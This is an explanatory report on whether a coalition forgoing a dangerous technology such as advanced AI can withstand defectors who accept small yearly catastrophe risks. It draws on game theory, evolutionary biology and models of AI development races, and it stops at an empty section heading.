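# Can a coalition committed to safety hold against defectors who accept a small yearly risk of catastrophe?

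## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Some technologies benefit whoever deploys them but carry a small chance of a disaster that would harm everyone, including those who did not deploy them. One possible example is a laboratory organism that might escape. Another, now widely debated, is artificial intelligence (AI) that its builders might fail to control. Suppose most of the states or companies able to deploy such a technology agree not to, but a few deploy it anyway. Those few grow richer or stronger while everyone shares the danger. The cautious majority may hold out, or it may shrink as members decide one by one that restraint makes them poorer and hardly any safer.

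If the coalition shrinks, the result is what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but they had more people per acre and tended to win fights over land.

In this report, the coalition is the set of actors who have agreed to forgo the risky technology. A defector is any actor, inside or outside the coalition, who deploys the technology. A risk is shared if the catastrophe would harm every actor, whoever caused it, and private if it would harm only the actor who took the risk, such as a climber who might fall. The yearly risk is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before.

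### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is p, the chance of avoiding one for T years is (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^T. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%. Ten defectors who add 0.1% each bring the yearly risk to about 1% and the risk over a century to about 63%. The average wait for a catastrophe drops from a thousand years to a hundred.

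At these rates no single year feels decisive, which is much of the difficulty. A technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 95% chance of going fifty years without one, so a clean record hardly distinguishes it from a harmless technology, and people can keep disagreeing in good faith about how large the risk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a similar puzzle. Someone wears a device that passes electric current through the body and may, every day for ten years, turn it up by one imperceptible notch in return for a thousand dollars. Each notch seems worth the money, but by the end the wearer would give up all the money to be back at zero. The analogy is loose, because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is small but not imperceptible, and an actor can weigh it against the benefits.

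### Ten actors and a temptation

In an invented example, ten equal actors each value their own survival at 1,000 units. An actor that defects by deploying the technology gains 4.5 units a year but adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk that all ten share. The defector's expected loss is 0.1% of 1,000, or 1 unit a year, which leaves it 3.5 units ahead. The other nine actors also lose 1 unit each, so the group's total expected loss is 10 units a year, compared with the defector's gain of 4.5.

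The table gives one actor's expected yearly payoff, counting universal restraint as zero.

| Other actors defecting | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −9 | −5.5 |

The two columns always differ by 3.5 in favor of defecting, so an actor that considers only its own payoff will defect whatever it expects the others to do. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with a payoff of −5.5.

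The trap exists for any gain between 1 and 10 units, not just 4.5. Defecting benefits the defector if the gain is above 1, and it harms the ten actors as a group if the gain is below 10. With a gain over 10, all of them would be better off if everyone deployed the technology, even with the danger. For n actors who each value survival at V, the trap runs from pV to npV, where p is now the yearly risk that each defector adds. A smaller risk therefore moves the trap toward smaller gains but does not eliminate it, and a larger number of actors widens it.

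If the gain stays at 4.5 and the risk varies, the trap covers risks between 0.045% and 0.45% a year for each defector. Many models of dangerous races assume 15% or even 60%. If each defector added 15% a year, its own expected loss would be 150 units against a gain of 4.5, and actors would hold back without a treaty. If cooperation survives in a model at that level of risk, the result may show only that actors avoid what is plainly bad for them, so each model also needs to be tested at about 0.1%.

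The example makes the coalition's prospects look better by assuming that a defector harms the others only through the added risk, whereas the defector's gain would often harm them too. The philosopher Philip Pettit described dilemmas in which a "foul-dealer" can leave the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His main case is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who gave up their weapons. In the example, the nine who abstain beside a single defector lose only 1 unit each, compared with the 5.5 they would each lose if all ten defected.

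### The games and the kinds of stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Universal defection among the ten actors is a Nash equilibrium, because an actor that switched to restraint alone would see its payoff fall from −5.5 to −9. Universal restraint is not, because any actor could gain 3.5 by defecting alone.

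That pattern makes the example a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the two-person game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing.

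Restraint in the example is also a contribution to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. An actor that abstains gives up 4.5 units and provides 1 unit of safety to each of the ten actors, including itself, for a total of 10 units.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) sets out much the same arithmetic for a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain of +1 but bears "only a fraction of -1", because the overgrazing hurts every herdsman. For one defector among ten actors, that fraction is a tenth. Hardin also discusses pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. Pollution is the closer match, because a defector in effect discharges risk. The pasture differs in that others' restraint improves the grass and makes grazing more tempting, whereas the ten actors face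 the same temptation of 3.5 however many abstain.

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate, and by defecting if it expects them to defect. The ten actors would be in this kind of game if every abstaining actor stopped trading with defectors, and each defector lost 0.5 units a year for each actor that cut it off, while the abstaining actors lost nothing. A lone defector would lose 4.5 units of trade and finish at −1, so no actor would want to defect first. But once three others had defected, a fourth would gain by joining them.

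The size of the danger can also determine which of these games the actors are playing. A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models two rivals who may each build a superhuman AI. Whoever finishes first dominates the other, unless the winning system escapes control and destroys both. The danger is the same whether one side builds or both do, so a side that expects its rival to build adds no danger by racing and gains a chance to win. If a side can trust its rival to wait, its better choice depends on the chance of losing control. When that chance is low, building is still better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a certain threshold, waiting is better and the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. This is a one-time risk, not a yearly one. At a risk of 0.1%, the same formula makes the game a stag hunt only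 if catastrophe is more than 999 times as bad as victory is good.

John Maynard Smith and George Price, who were studying animal fights, called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. The formal test, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), is that the common strategy earns more against itself than a newcomer earns against it or, if those two are equal, earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Restraint among the ten is unstable in a similar sense. A lone defector gets 3.5 and its neighbours get −1 each, a difference of 4.5. The shared loss falls equally on all of them, so a defector does better than its neighbours even if its gain is too small to cover its own risk. According to *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*,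 evolutionary game theory predicts a slide into the tragedy of the commons unless something else is added, such as punishment, institutions or a threshold.

Economists who study treaties took their idea of stability from cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues found that firms outside a cartel get a disproportionate share of the benefits it creates, but that some stable cartel always exists when the firms are finite in number and have the same costs. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, applies their test to countries, counting a coalition as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If the members of a ten-actor coalition merely promise restraint and keep to it when somebody leaves, no coalition passes, because leaving always gains 3.5. If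 the remaining members reconsider after a departure, a coalition of five can pass, for reasons covered with the treaty models.

Finus also distinguishes two kinds of free-riding, staying out of an agreement and joining it only to cheat. Most models study one and assume the other doesn't happen, but a coalition against a dangerous technology has to survive both without outside enforcement. Barrett (1994) stresses in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no third party can enforce a treaty between countries, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest.

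### What the coalition may and may not do

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his examples were taxes, parking fines and laws against robbing banks, which all need a state to enforce them. The harder question is whether a coalition can stop defection without war, deception or a central authority, and the answer depends on what counts as each of these.

In this report, war means the use or threat of armed force on any scale. The United Nations Charter distinguishes armed force from other measures. Article 41 allows the Security Council to call for measures short of armed force, including a complete break in trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, including blockades. A coalition that renounces war may therefore embargo a defector but may not blockade its ports or bomb even one laboratory.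 The coalition could not easily justify such acts as self-defence, because Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that runs a dangerous machine on its own territory is not obviously attacking anyone.

Deception means leading others to believe something false in order to gain an advantage or secure their compliance. A member deceives if it publicly renounces the technology but secretly keeps a stock of it. A coalition deceives if it bluffs about its power to detect cheating or passes off sabotage as an accident. Keeping a design confidential is not deception, and neither is a surprise inspection under rules that everyone has accepted.

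A central authority is a body able to impose its decisions on every actor, such as a world government or a dominant power. Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state, which is based on a monopoly of legitimate force, and extends it to the whole world. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls well short of this because it cannot compel countries. It helps them with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons. The boundary can be unclear. For example, Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s.

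The remaining options are reciprocity, exclusion, payment, inspection and defence. Reciprocity means answering conduct in kind. In the example, a lone defector gains 3.5 units a year but would lose 5.5 if the other nine all defected in reply, though carrying out that threat would multiply everyone's danger by ten. Exclusion denies defectors trade, finance or knowledge. To deter a lone defector in the example, it must take away more than 3.5 units a year. The excluders usually lose something too, which invites second-order free riding, where members cooperate but leave others to punish defectors.

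If one defector returns to restraint, the other nine actors together gain 9 units a year, so they could pay it 4 and still be 5 better off. But paying defectors gives every actor a reason to threaten defection. Inspection changes no payoff by itself, but it can reveal a secret breach within the response window, the time the others have to act before the breach becomes decisive. Defence protects cautious actors against conquest or economic pressure by a defector that has pulled ahead, but it doesn't protect them from the shared catastrophe unless it can also contain the catastrophe.

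Means like these work in some places. Assadi answers Hardin with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. But a fisher who cheats takes the spot of a neighbour who is out on the water and can see it happen, whereas a hidden laboratory has no one in that position to notice it.

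### Where opinions divide

The most pessimistic view is that selection favours risk-takers, who grow faster than cautious actors and eventually replace them or turn them into imitators. A related argument is that in a race, the most reckless competitor sets the level of risk for everyone, however careful the others are. The opposing view is that a grave enough shared danger makes restraint self-interested, so that "nature herself enforces" the agreement, as Barrett later wrote about climate thresholds. Others expect a coalition to hold because its members deal with one another year after year and can watch for and punish defectors themselves. Some economists would instead build a club that denies defectors benefits worth more to them than the technology. And some think a determined defector would defeat all of these arrangements, which leaves only force or a central authority.

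## The case that selection favours risk-takers

In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Ronn writes that natural selection requires the members of a population to differ, those differences to affect how well they survive, and the survivors to pass on their traits. None of these conditions requires genes, so Ronn applies them to companies and countries as well as animals. He concludes that without laws or incentives to protect cooperation, defectors thrive in a mixed population until everyone is a defector.

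Those who use a dangerous technology may destroy themselves, but whether that risk limits the technology's use depends on who else the disaster would destroy.

### Growth under a shared danger

Suppose defectors start with 5% of the world's wealth, the coalition starts with the rest, and the defectors' wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster. The coalition is 19 times as rich at the start, so the defectors catch up when e^(0.02t) = 19. This gives t = ln 19 / 0.02, or about 147 years.

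A yearly risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone cuts both groups' expected future wealth by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. If no such catastrophe has happened after 147 years, the defectors will hold half of the total wealth.

A private risk slows the defectors slightly. At 0.1% a year, they lose on average a thousandth of their combined wealth each year, which reduces their advantage from 2 points to 1.9 and delays the halfway mark to about 155 years. This delay is an average over many defectors. A lone defector has about a 14% chance of being wiped out before the halfway mark, and otherwise reaches it without delay.

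| | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until defectors hold half, if the risk is private | 155 | 296 | never |
| Years until defectors hold half, if the risk is shared | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| Chance of lasting 147 years, if the risk is shared | 86% | 23% | almost nil |

A private risk of 15% a year would ruin the defectors, whose wealth relative to the coalition's would halve about every five years. A model with private risks that large can therefore make caution look like the winning strategy. A shared risk of 15% would not favour caution, because it falls on both groups, and it would end the contest early. The pessimistic argument is strongest when the risk is shared and small, because the defectors then have time to take over.

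The yearly risk would probably rise above 0.1% as the defectors grew. If it rose in proportion to their share of wealth, it would reach 1% when they held half, and the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe would be about 53% instead of 86%. The chance of lasting 294 years, by which time they would hold 95%, would be about 5%. The growing danger would never slow the defectors down relative to the coalition.

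Selection can even spread a choice that hurts the actor who makes it, as the example of ten actors showed. If the gain were 0.5 units a year instead of 4.5, a lone defector would end up at −0.5, still ahead of its neighbours at −1.

The weakest assumption is that the growth advantage lasts for 147 years, but growth gaps of that overall size have happened. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, so its economy grew roughly 17-fold relative to everyone else's. Britain's lead later shrank because other countries industrialised too. A gap that closed that way would be little comfort to a coalition, because its own members would be adopting the technology.

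### Populations that evolve themselves to death

Biologists have found ways in which natural selection could kill off a whole population, though Darwin believed it "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) reviews models in which a healthy population adapts until it can no longer survive. It offers this as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, in which the environment changes and a species fails to adapt fast enough.

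Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example with consumers that feed on a shared resource. A consumer's growth rate is esN − m, minus a term for competition with other consumers, where s is how hard the consumer harvests, N is the resource's density, e is how efficiently the consumer turns food into offspring, and m is its death rate. A mutant that harvests harder has a higher s but faces the same N as everyone else, so it always spreads. As harder harvesting becomes common, N falls. The resource breeds poorly when it is sparse, and once harvesting passes a certain intensity, both the resource and its consumers die out.

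This closely resembles a shared risk, because the harm reaches every consumer through N and so never puts the one that caused it at a disadvantage to the others. One difference is that the consumers are safe until harvesting reaches the threshold, whereas the coalition is in some danger from the first defector onward.

Evolutionary suicide also requires extinction to be sudden. If a population shrank gradually to zero, its last members would live in almost empty surroundings, where a strategy that could not survive also could not spread. A small yearly risk of catastrophe easily meets this requirement, since it may do no harm until the year the catastrophe happens.

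There is less evidence from living populations. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide appears in various ecological models, but empirical researchers have paid it little attention. The best-known experiments use the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather into a mound, where only a small minority become spores. Some mutants produce few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. These cheaters have repeatedly spread fast in the laboratory, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in some cases the populations then crashed or died out.

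Yeast populations, by contrast, can survive an invasion by cheaters. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sugar for their neighbours as well as themselves, while cheaters save the effort of making it. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial* (2013) describes sixty cultures that started with different densities and different shares of cooperators. When cheaters invaded a healthy population of cooperators, they spread, but the population settled at a new equilibrium and its productivity hardly fell.

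Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, call the first kind of outcome a collapsing tragedy and the second a component tragedy. Trees competing for light are a typical component tragedy. They waste growth on tall trunks to avoid shade, and the forest produces less but survives. Only two of the more than two dozen cases in the review's table are collapses, one in microbes and the other a theoretical prediction for fish. Collapses may be undercounted, because a group that has collapsed is no longer there to study.

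Rankin and colleagues give diminishing returns as one reason a tragedy of the commons can stop short of collapse, since each further increase in selfishness brings a smaller gain. Defection could stop for the same reason if a technology is worth less to the fourth defector than to the first. But even if it stopped at three defectors, each adding a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would still be about 26%.

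Selection between species can also limit selfishness. *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, by Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, modelled a species whose members waste energy fighting each other. Alone, the species became only slightly less numerous, but it died out when it had to compete with a peaceful species. In simulations of isolated species, extinctions roughly halved the typical incentive to be selfish among the survivors, and competition between species halved it again. This works because there are many species and some survive when others die out, whereas a catastrophe that strikes every society would leave no careful society to replace the reckless ones.

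### A race in which teams copy the winners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory to a race to develop AI. In the basic version, two teams compete over W rounds. They share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also wins a much larger prize B, which they split if they tie. A safe team incurs a cost c every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

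A team that is always unsafe runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. This risk is for the whole race, not for each year or round, and it is proportionately lower for a team that is unsafe only some of the time. In each round, an unsafe team also has a chance of being caught and losing that round's benefit.

If nobody gets caught, two safe teams each earn b/2 − c per round, and two unsafe teams each earn b/2. When a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns b/(s + 1) − c and the unsafe team earns sb/(s + 1). The prize is added to these payoffs.

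Each team is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe teams start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The table gives average payoffs per round, including the prize, for b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, with no chance of getting caught.

| Strategy | Against an always-safe team | Against an always-unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
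| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 2.0 |
| Always unsafe, disaster risk 60% | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| Always unsafe, disaster risk 0.1% | 152.2 | 76.9 |

At a risk of 60%, the teams face a dilemma. Each team gets 51 if all are safe and 30.8 if all are unsafe, but a single unsafe team gets 61 if the others are safe. Conditional safety hardly helps, because a team that waits one round before responding falls behind and never catches up.

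Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try another strategy at random. Two thresholds determine the outcome when the prize dwarfs the earnings from each round:

- **What is best for the teams.** Two safe teams average B/2W each per round, and two unsafe teams average (1 − p)sB/2W. Universal safety is better if p > 1 − 1/s.
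- **What selection produces.** Safe teams win half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe teams win a whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and they win it s times as fast. Safety spreads more easily than its opposite only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the teams would be better off if they were safe, but selection makes them unsafe. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins the prize, while the lower threshold stays at 33%.

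At a risk of 0.1% the dilemma almost disappears, because selection produces unsafe development and unsafe development also gives the teams the highest payoff, unless it makes them less than about 0.1% faster. Converting to a yearly risk changes little. At 0.1% a year, an unsafe race with s = 1.5 would have to last about 405 years before the total risk reached 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is this low.

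That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a team can lose only its winnings in a disaster, and that nobody outside the race loses anything. If each team could also lose something it had before the race, such as its survival, universal safety would be better even at a 0.1% risk, once that loss exceeded about 250 times the prize. A loss that large is plausible for a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

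Han and colleagues test a version in which a safe team also loses its winnings when disaster strikes its unsafe rival. This does not change the thresholds in a short race, because the safe team has already lost the prize and has almost nothing else to lose. But safe teams in other races still keep all their winnings. If one disaster struck the whole population, the factor 1 − p would apply to every team's payoff and drop out of the comparison between them. There would be no 78% threshold, and selection would favour unsafe teams at any level of risk.

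The coalition has a better chance in slow races. When W is very large, the prize matters little and teams depend on what they earn each round, so the chance of getting caught becomes important. With the same values of b, c and s, always-safe teams do better than unsafe ones if unsafe teams have at least about a 49% chance of getting caught in each round, even if the risk of disaster is zero. Detection can therefore keep teams cautious in this model when the risk of disaster is small and would not deter them by itself.

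### Whether societies evolve this way

Biologists generally doubt that selection between groups achieves much unless there are many groups and they die and multiply often. Ten or even two hundred states, most of which survive for generations, are too few and too long-lived for selection to have much effect. There are also far fewer states than bacteria, and chance matters more in small populations. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil*, selection reduces cooperation to the point of extinction in a large, isolated population of microbes, but in finite populations chance sometimes stops cheaters from spreading.

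This objection is stronger against Han and colleagues' model, in which teams repeatedly copy one another, than against the argument from compound growth. That argument does not require any state to die or multiply. It applies even to one defector and one coalition, as long as the difference in growth lasts.

Assadi's example of farming shows that competition can transform human societies against their wishes. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. The writer Jared Diamond called this "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Scattered Stone Age bands could not have agreed on a worldwide ban even if they had foreseen the result. Today's governments can at least meet and talk, so the example is better evidence that competition can transform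 societies in this way than that it must do so.

Governments, unlike microbes, can also foresee the defectors' growth. In the example of 5% growing to 50%, the defectors would hold about 12% after fifty years and 28% after a hundred, so the coalition would have decades to respond. But a government that expects to fall behind may defect early, and imitation can raise the defectors' share much faster than growth can. If 1% of the coalition's remaining wealth moved to the defectors each year, on top of the 2-point growth gap, they would reach 50% in about 41 years instead of 147.

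Assadi admits that deliberate choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this makes them less competitive. He argues that such freedom exists because people are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes so fast that no practice stays advantageous long enough to drive out the others. The freedom may not last, since both conditions could end if growth and invention eventually ran out. For the next century or so, though, rapid technological change favours the coalition, because a defector's lead may disappear when the next technology arrives.

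Selection can favour caution if disasters are frequent, survivable and harmful mainly to those who cause them. Immune systems evolved under roughly these conditions, since infections are common and many victims survive. To cancel a 2-percentage-point growth advantage, accidents would have to cost defectors about 2% of their wealth a year on average, for instance through one accident every ten years that destroyed 18% of it. A technology whose only danger is a 0.1% yearly chance of ruining everyone causes no smaller accidents that would hold defectors back. If a technology also causes small accidents, defectors may learn to prevent those without making the large one any less likely.

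A survivable disaster that hurt everyone equally would not change the balance of wealth, but it might persuade defectors to stop and wavering members to stay. That effect would depend on foresight rather than selection, and a coalition cannot count on a disaster that is large enough to persuade people and small enough to survive.

### What could hold competition back

Assadi argues that any of three conditions could in principle stop competition from deciding the future, and he finds it hard to see what else would. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Many separate actors could coordinate well enough to prevent those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

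Assadi therefore takes the chance that all three conditions fail as the minimum probability of an evolutionary future. Someone who thinks each condition has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, should put the probability at 12.5% or more. To get a minimum below 1% with equal odds for each condition, they would need to be about 80% confident that each one holds. Assadi presents the calculation as a reason not to dismiss the possibility and does not offer his own estimate.

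The coalition tries to meet the second condition. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi explains why even rational rivals may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. Each may know things about its own strength that the others don't, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 to avoid it. Nothing then stops the stronger country from using its new resources to demand more.

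A fast-growing defector poses the same problem. If it grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the coalition, its relative wealth would increase about 2.7-fold in fifty years, so a bargain that satisfied it today might not satisfy it then. One remedy Assadi mentions is for treaty members to deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break the treaty. The deposits would have to grow as fast as the gains from defecting.

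Defence can let a group survive without agreement. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, kept foraging because farmers could not cross the sea to reach them. Some still forage today. Modern weapons can also protect the weaker side. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would. A coalition that has renounced the threat of armed force could not copy North Korea, but it could still fortify its borders, computer networks and supply chains.

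Such defences would let members fall behind economically without fear of conquest, removing one of the main reasons to imitate defectors. But they would not protect members from a catastrophe that changed the atmosphere, and neither would the sea that kept farmers away from the Andaman Islands. Assadi's estimate of the chance of an evolutionary future leaves out this danger, because he treats human extinction as a separate possibility and assumes for the estimate that it does not happen.

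Defence could still reduce the shared risk indirectly. Suppose it removed all pressure to imitate the defectors, and their use of the technology stayed at its original scale, with a risk of 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for 294 years would then be about 75%, compared with 5% if the defectors took over and the risk grew with them. But securing the coalition's borders would not stop the defectors from expanding their use of the technology at home, which would increase the risk to everyone.

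## The case that the most reckless competitor sets the risk

Selection takes time, because some actors have to outgrow or copy others. But rational rivals can become just as reckless in a single decision, even if each fears a catastrophe far more than it wants to win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows how this can happen in a contest where taking risks improves a player's chances of winning.

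The first example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in the American bomb project feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to submit to the Nazis than to run any such risk. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls the idea of such an exact limit "pure fantasy", because the danger depended on whether the physicists had the right model. Bomb designers sometimes had the wrong one, as when a later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated.

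### How caution stops paying

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses x, how loosely it restrains its own version of a technology. A catastrophe strikes everyone if the loosest choice reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance. F(x) is the chance that x is loose enough to cause it. If there is no catastrophe, a player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where α measures how decisive the contest is. At α = 2, a player twice as loose as its only rival has an 80% chance of winning. Winning is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1.

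A player that is more careful than the least careful one can relax to that level and raise its chance of winning without adding any danger. So in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random, all the players choose the same level of caution, even those who care much more about the danger than the others do.

If everyone has chosen the same level of risk and one player considers going further, the extra danger is the same whichever player it is, but the benefit is proportional to π, how much that player values winning. If the player with the highest π prefers not to go further, so do all the others. The level of risk therefore depends only on that player, and a group with one eager player and nine cautious ones is no safer than a group of ten eager players.

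Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium because, once all the other players have abandoned restraint, a player that still shows any lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger.

The ten actors in the earlier example faced a milder problem, because each defector added to the danger and so lost something by defecting. In Polborn's model, a second defector that is no more reckless than the first adds no danger and so loses nothing. Which version is more accurate depends on the source of the danger. The earlier example fits laboratories that might each leak an organism, since ten are more dangerous than one. Polborn's model fits the risk that a bomb ignites the atmosphere, since if one bomb of a certain size cannot do so, a second of that size cannot either.

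Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch, so no one can leave the work to the neighbours. Polborn cites a 1983 analysis in which the economist Jack Hirshleifer found that people provide considerably more of this kind of public good than of an ordinary one. Hirshleifer also argued that they would naturally settle on the best available equilibrium, so recklessness need not prevail just because it is one of the equilibria. Nobody profits from having the lowest stretch of sea wall, but Polborn's players improve their chances of winning by being the least careful.

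### When restraint can hold

For a level of restraint to be an equilibrium, it has to satisfy this condition:

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

The left side measures the temptation to loosen a little further. On the right, ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a player loosens by 1%. For example, if loosening by 1% cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, a fall of 2%, then ε is 2.

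With a prize worth as much as survival (π = 1) and α = 2, the left side is about 0.33 for two players and 0.16 for ten. Two rivals will therefore hold back only if loosening by 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least a third of a percent. For ten rivals, a cut of about 0.16% is enough. If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the best equilibrium has a 25% chance of catastrophe with two players and about 14% with ten.

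Two rivals are the worst case because loosening safety slightly raises a developer's chance of winning most when it has only one opponent. With ten players, each has only a 10% chance of winning, and a slight loosening changes that by less. A catastrophe is hardly less bad for a developer when there are more rivals, since "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, however many others die. When the prize π is 1, three rivals are exactly as bad as two, and when it is smaller, two are worse. A lone developer has no one to beat, so the left side is zero.

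If a coalition persuades eight of ten competitors to leave the contest, the remaining two may become more reckless than the ten were. But this comparison assumes that the most eager competitor is equally eager in both groups, and a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually eager to win. If the most eager of ten valued winning about 2.3 times as much as the most eager of two, the larger group would be just as reckless.

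The condition also covers only small loosenings, and in a larger group a big one can be worthwhile. Polborn gives an example with a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 30, for which the formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 21% with ten. But at 21%, one of the ten could loosen by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while adding only 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Such a move remains worthwhile until that risk reaches about 34%. Two players are still the worst case in this example, but by a smaller margin than the formula suggests.

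### The same contest with a small risk

Rivals have less reason to stop when a technology is only slightly dangerous. Suppose again that the danger rises in proportion to looseness, but reaches only 0.1% when a player drops every restraint, so that ε never exceeds about 0.001. With α = 2, two rivals will drop every restraint if winning is worth more than about 1/500 as much as survival, and ten will do so if it is worth more than about 1/180 as much. If the danger could reach 50%, two rivals could agree to keep some restraint however large the prize.

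Each player then runs a 0.1% risk and has the same chance of winning as if everyone had been careful. The dilemma in Han and colleagues' race almost disappeared at this level of risk, but Polborn's remains because being looser only takes the prize from someone else. If looser technology also made the world richer, some of the danger might be worth accepting.

In Polborn's model, complete safety is never an equilibrium if at least one competitor wants to win and looser safety improves its chances. Polborn assumes that danger increases smoothly from zero, so loosening safety slightly from the completely safe level adds almost no danger.

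In the model, players choose once, simultaneously, and cannot punish one another. It describes what happens when the cautious players do nothing about the reckless one. If they dealt with each other repeatedly, they could use threats and rewards. The model does suggest that sanctions would need to target the most eager player, because reducing that player's gain from winning would let everyone be more careful, while persuading players who were already less eager would change nothing.

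The risk in Polborn's model is also one-time. If the loosest design proves safe, it stays safe, so a yearly risk arises only if the rivals keep pushing further. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm sets the yearly risk, which disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than when another year of development would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the yearly risk, assuming its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop at that point because the other will see it and stop too. At a yearly risk of 15%, the firms stop by the time a year's progress adds less than 15% to profits. At 0.1%, they may continue until it adds less than 0.1%, which could take a very long time.

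A monopolist follows a similar rule, so if the risk is small, removing the competition might not stop development for long either. The firms in this model consider only their own lost profits in a disaster, not the harm to anyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also show how the limit can fail. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, neither wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are wrong.

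Small risks also make racing easier to sustain when firms can pause and restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as showing that firms can sustain a perpetual race when the risk is low but not when it is high.

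### When only the winner's safety counts

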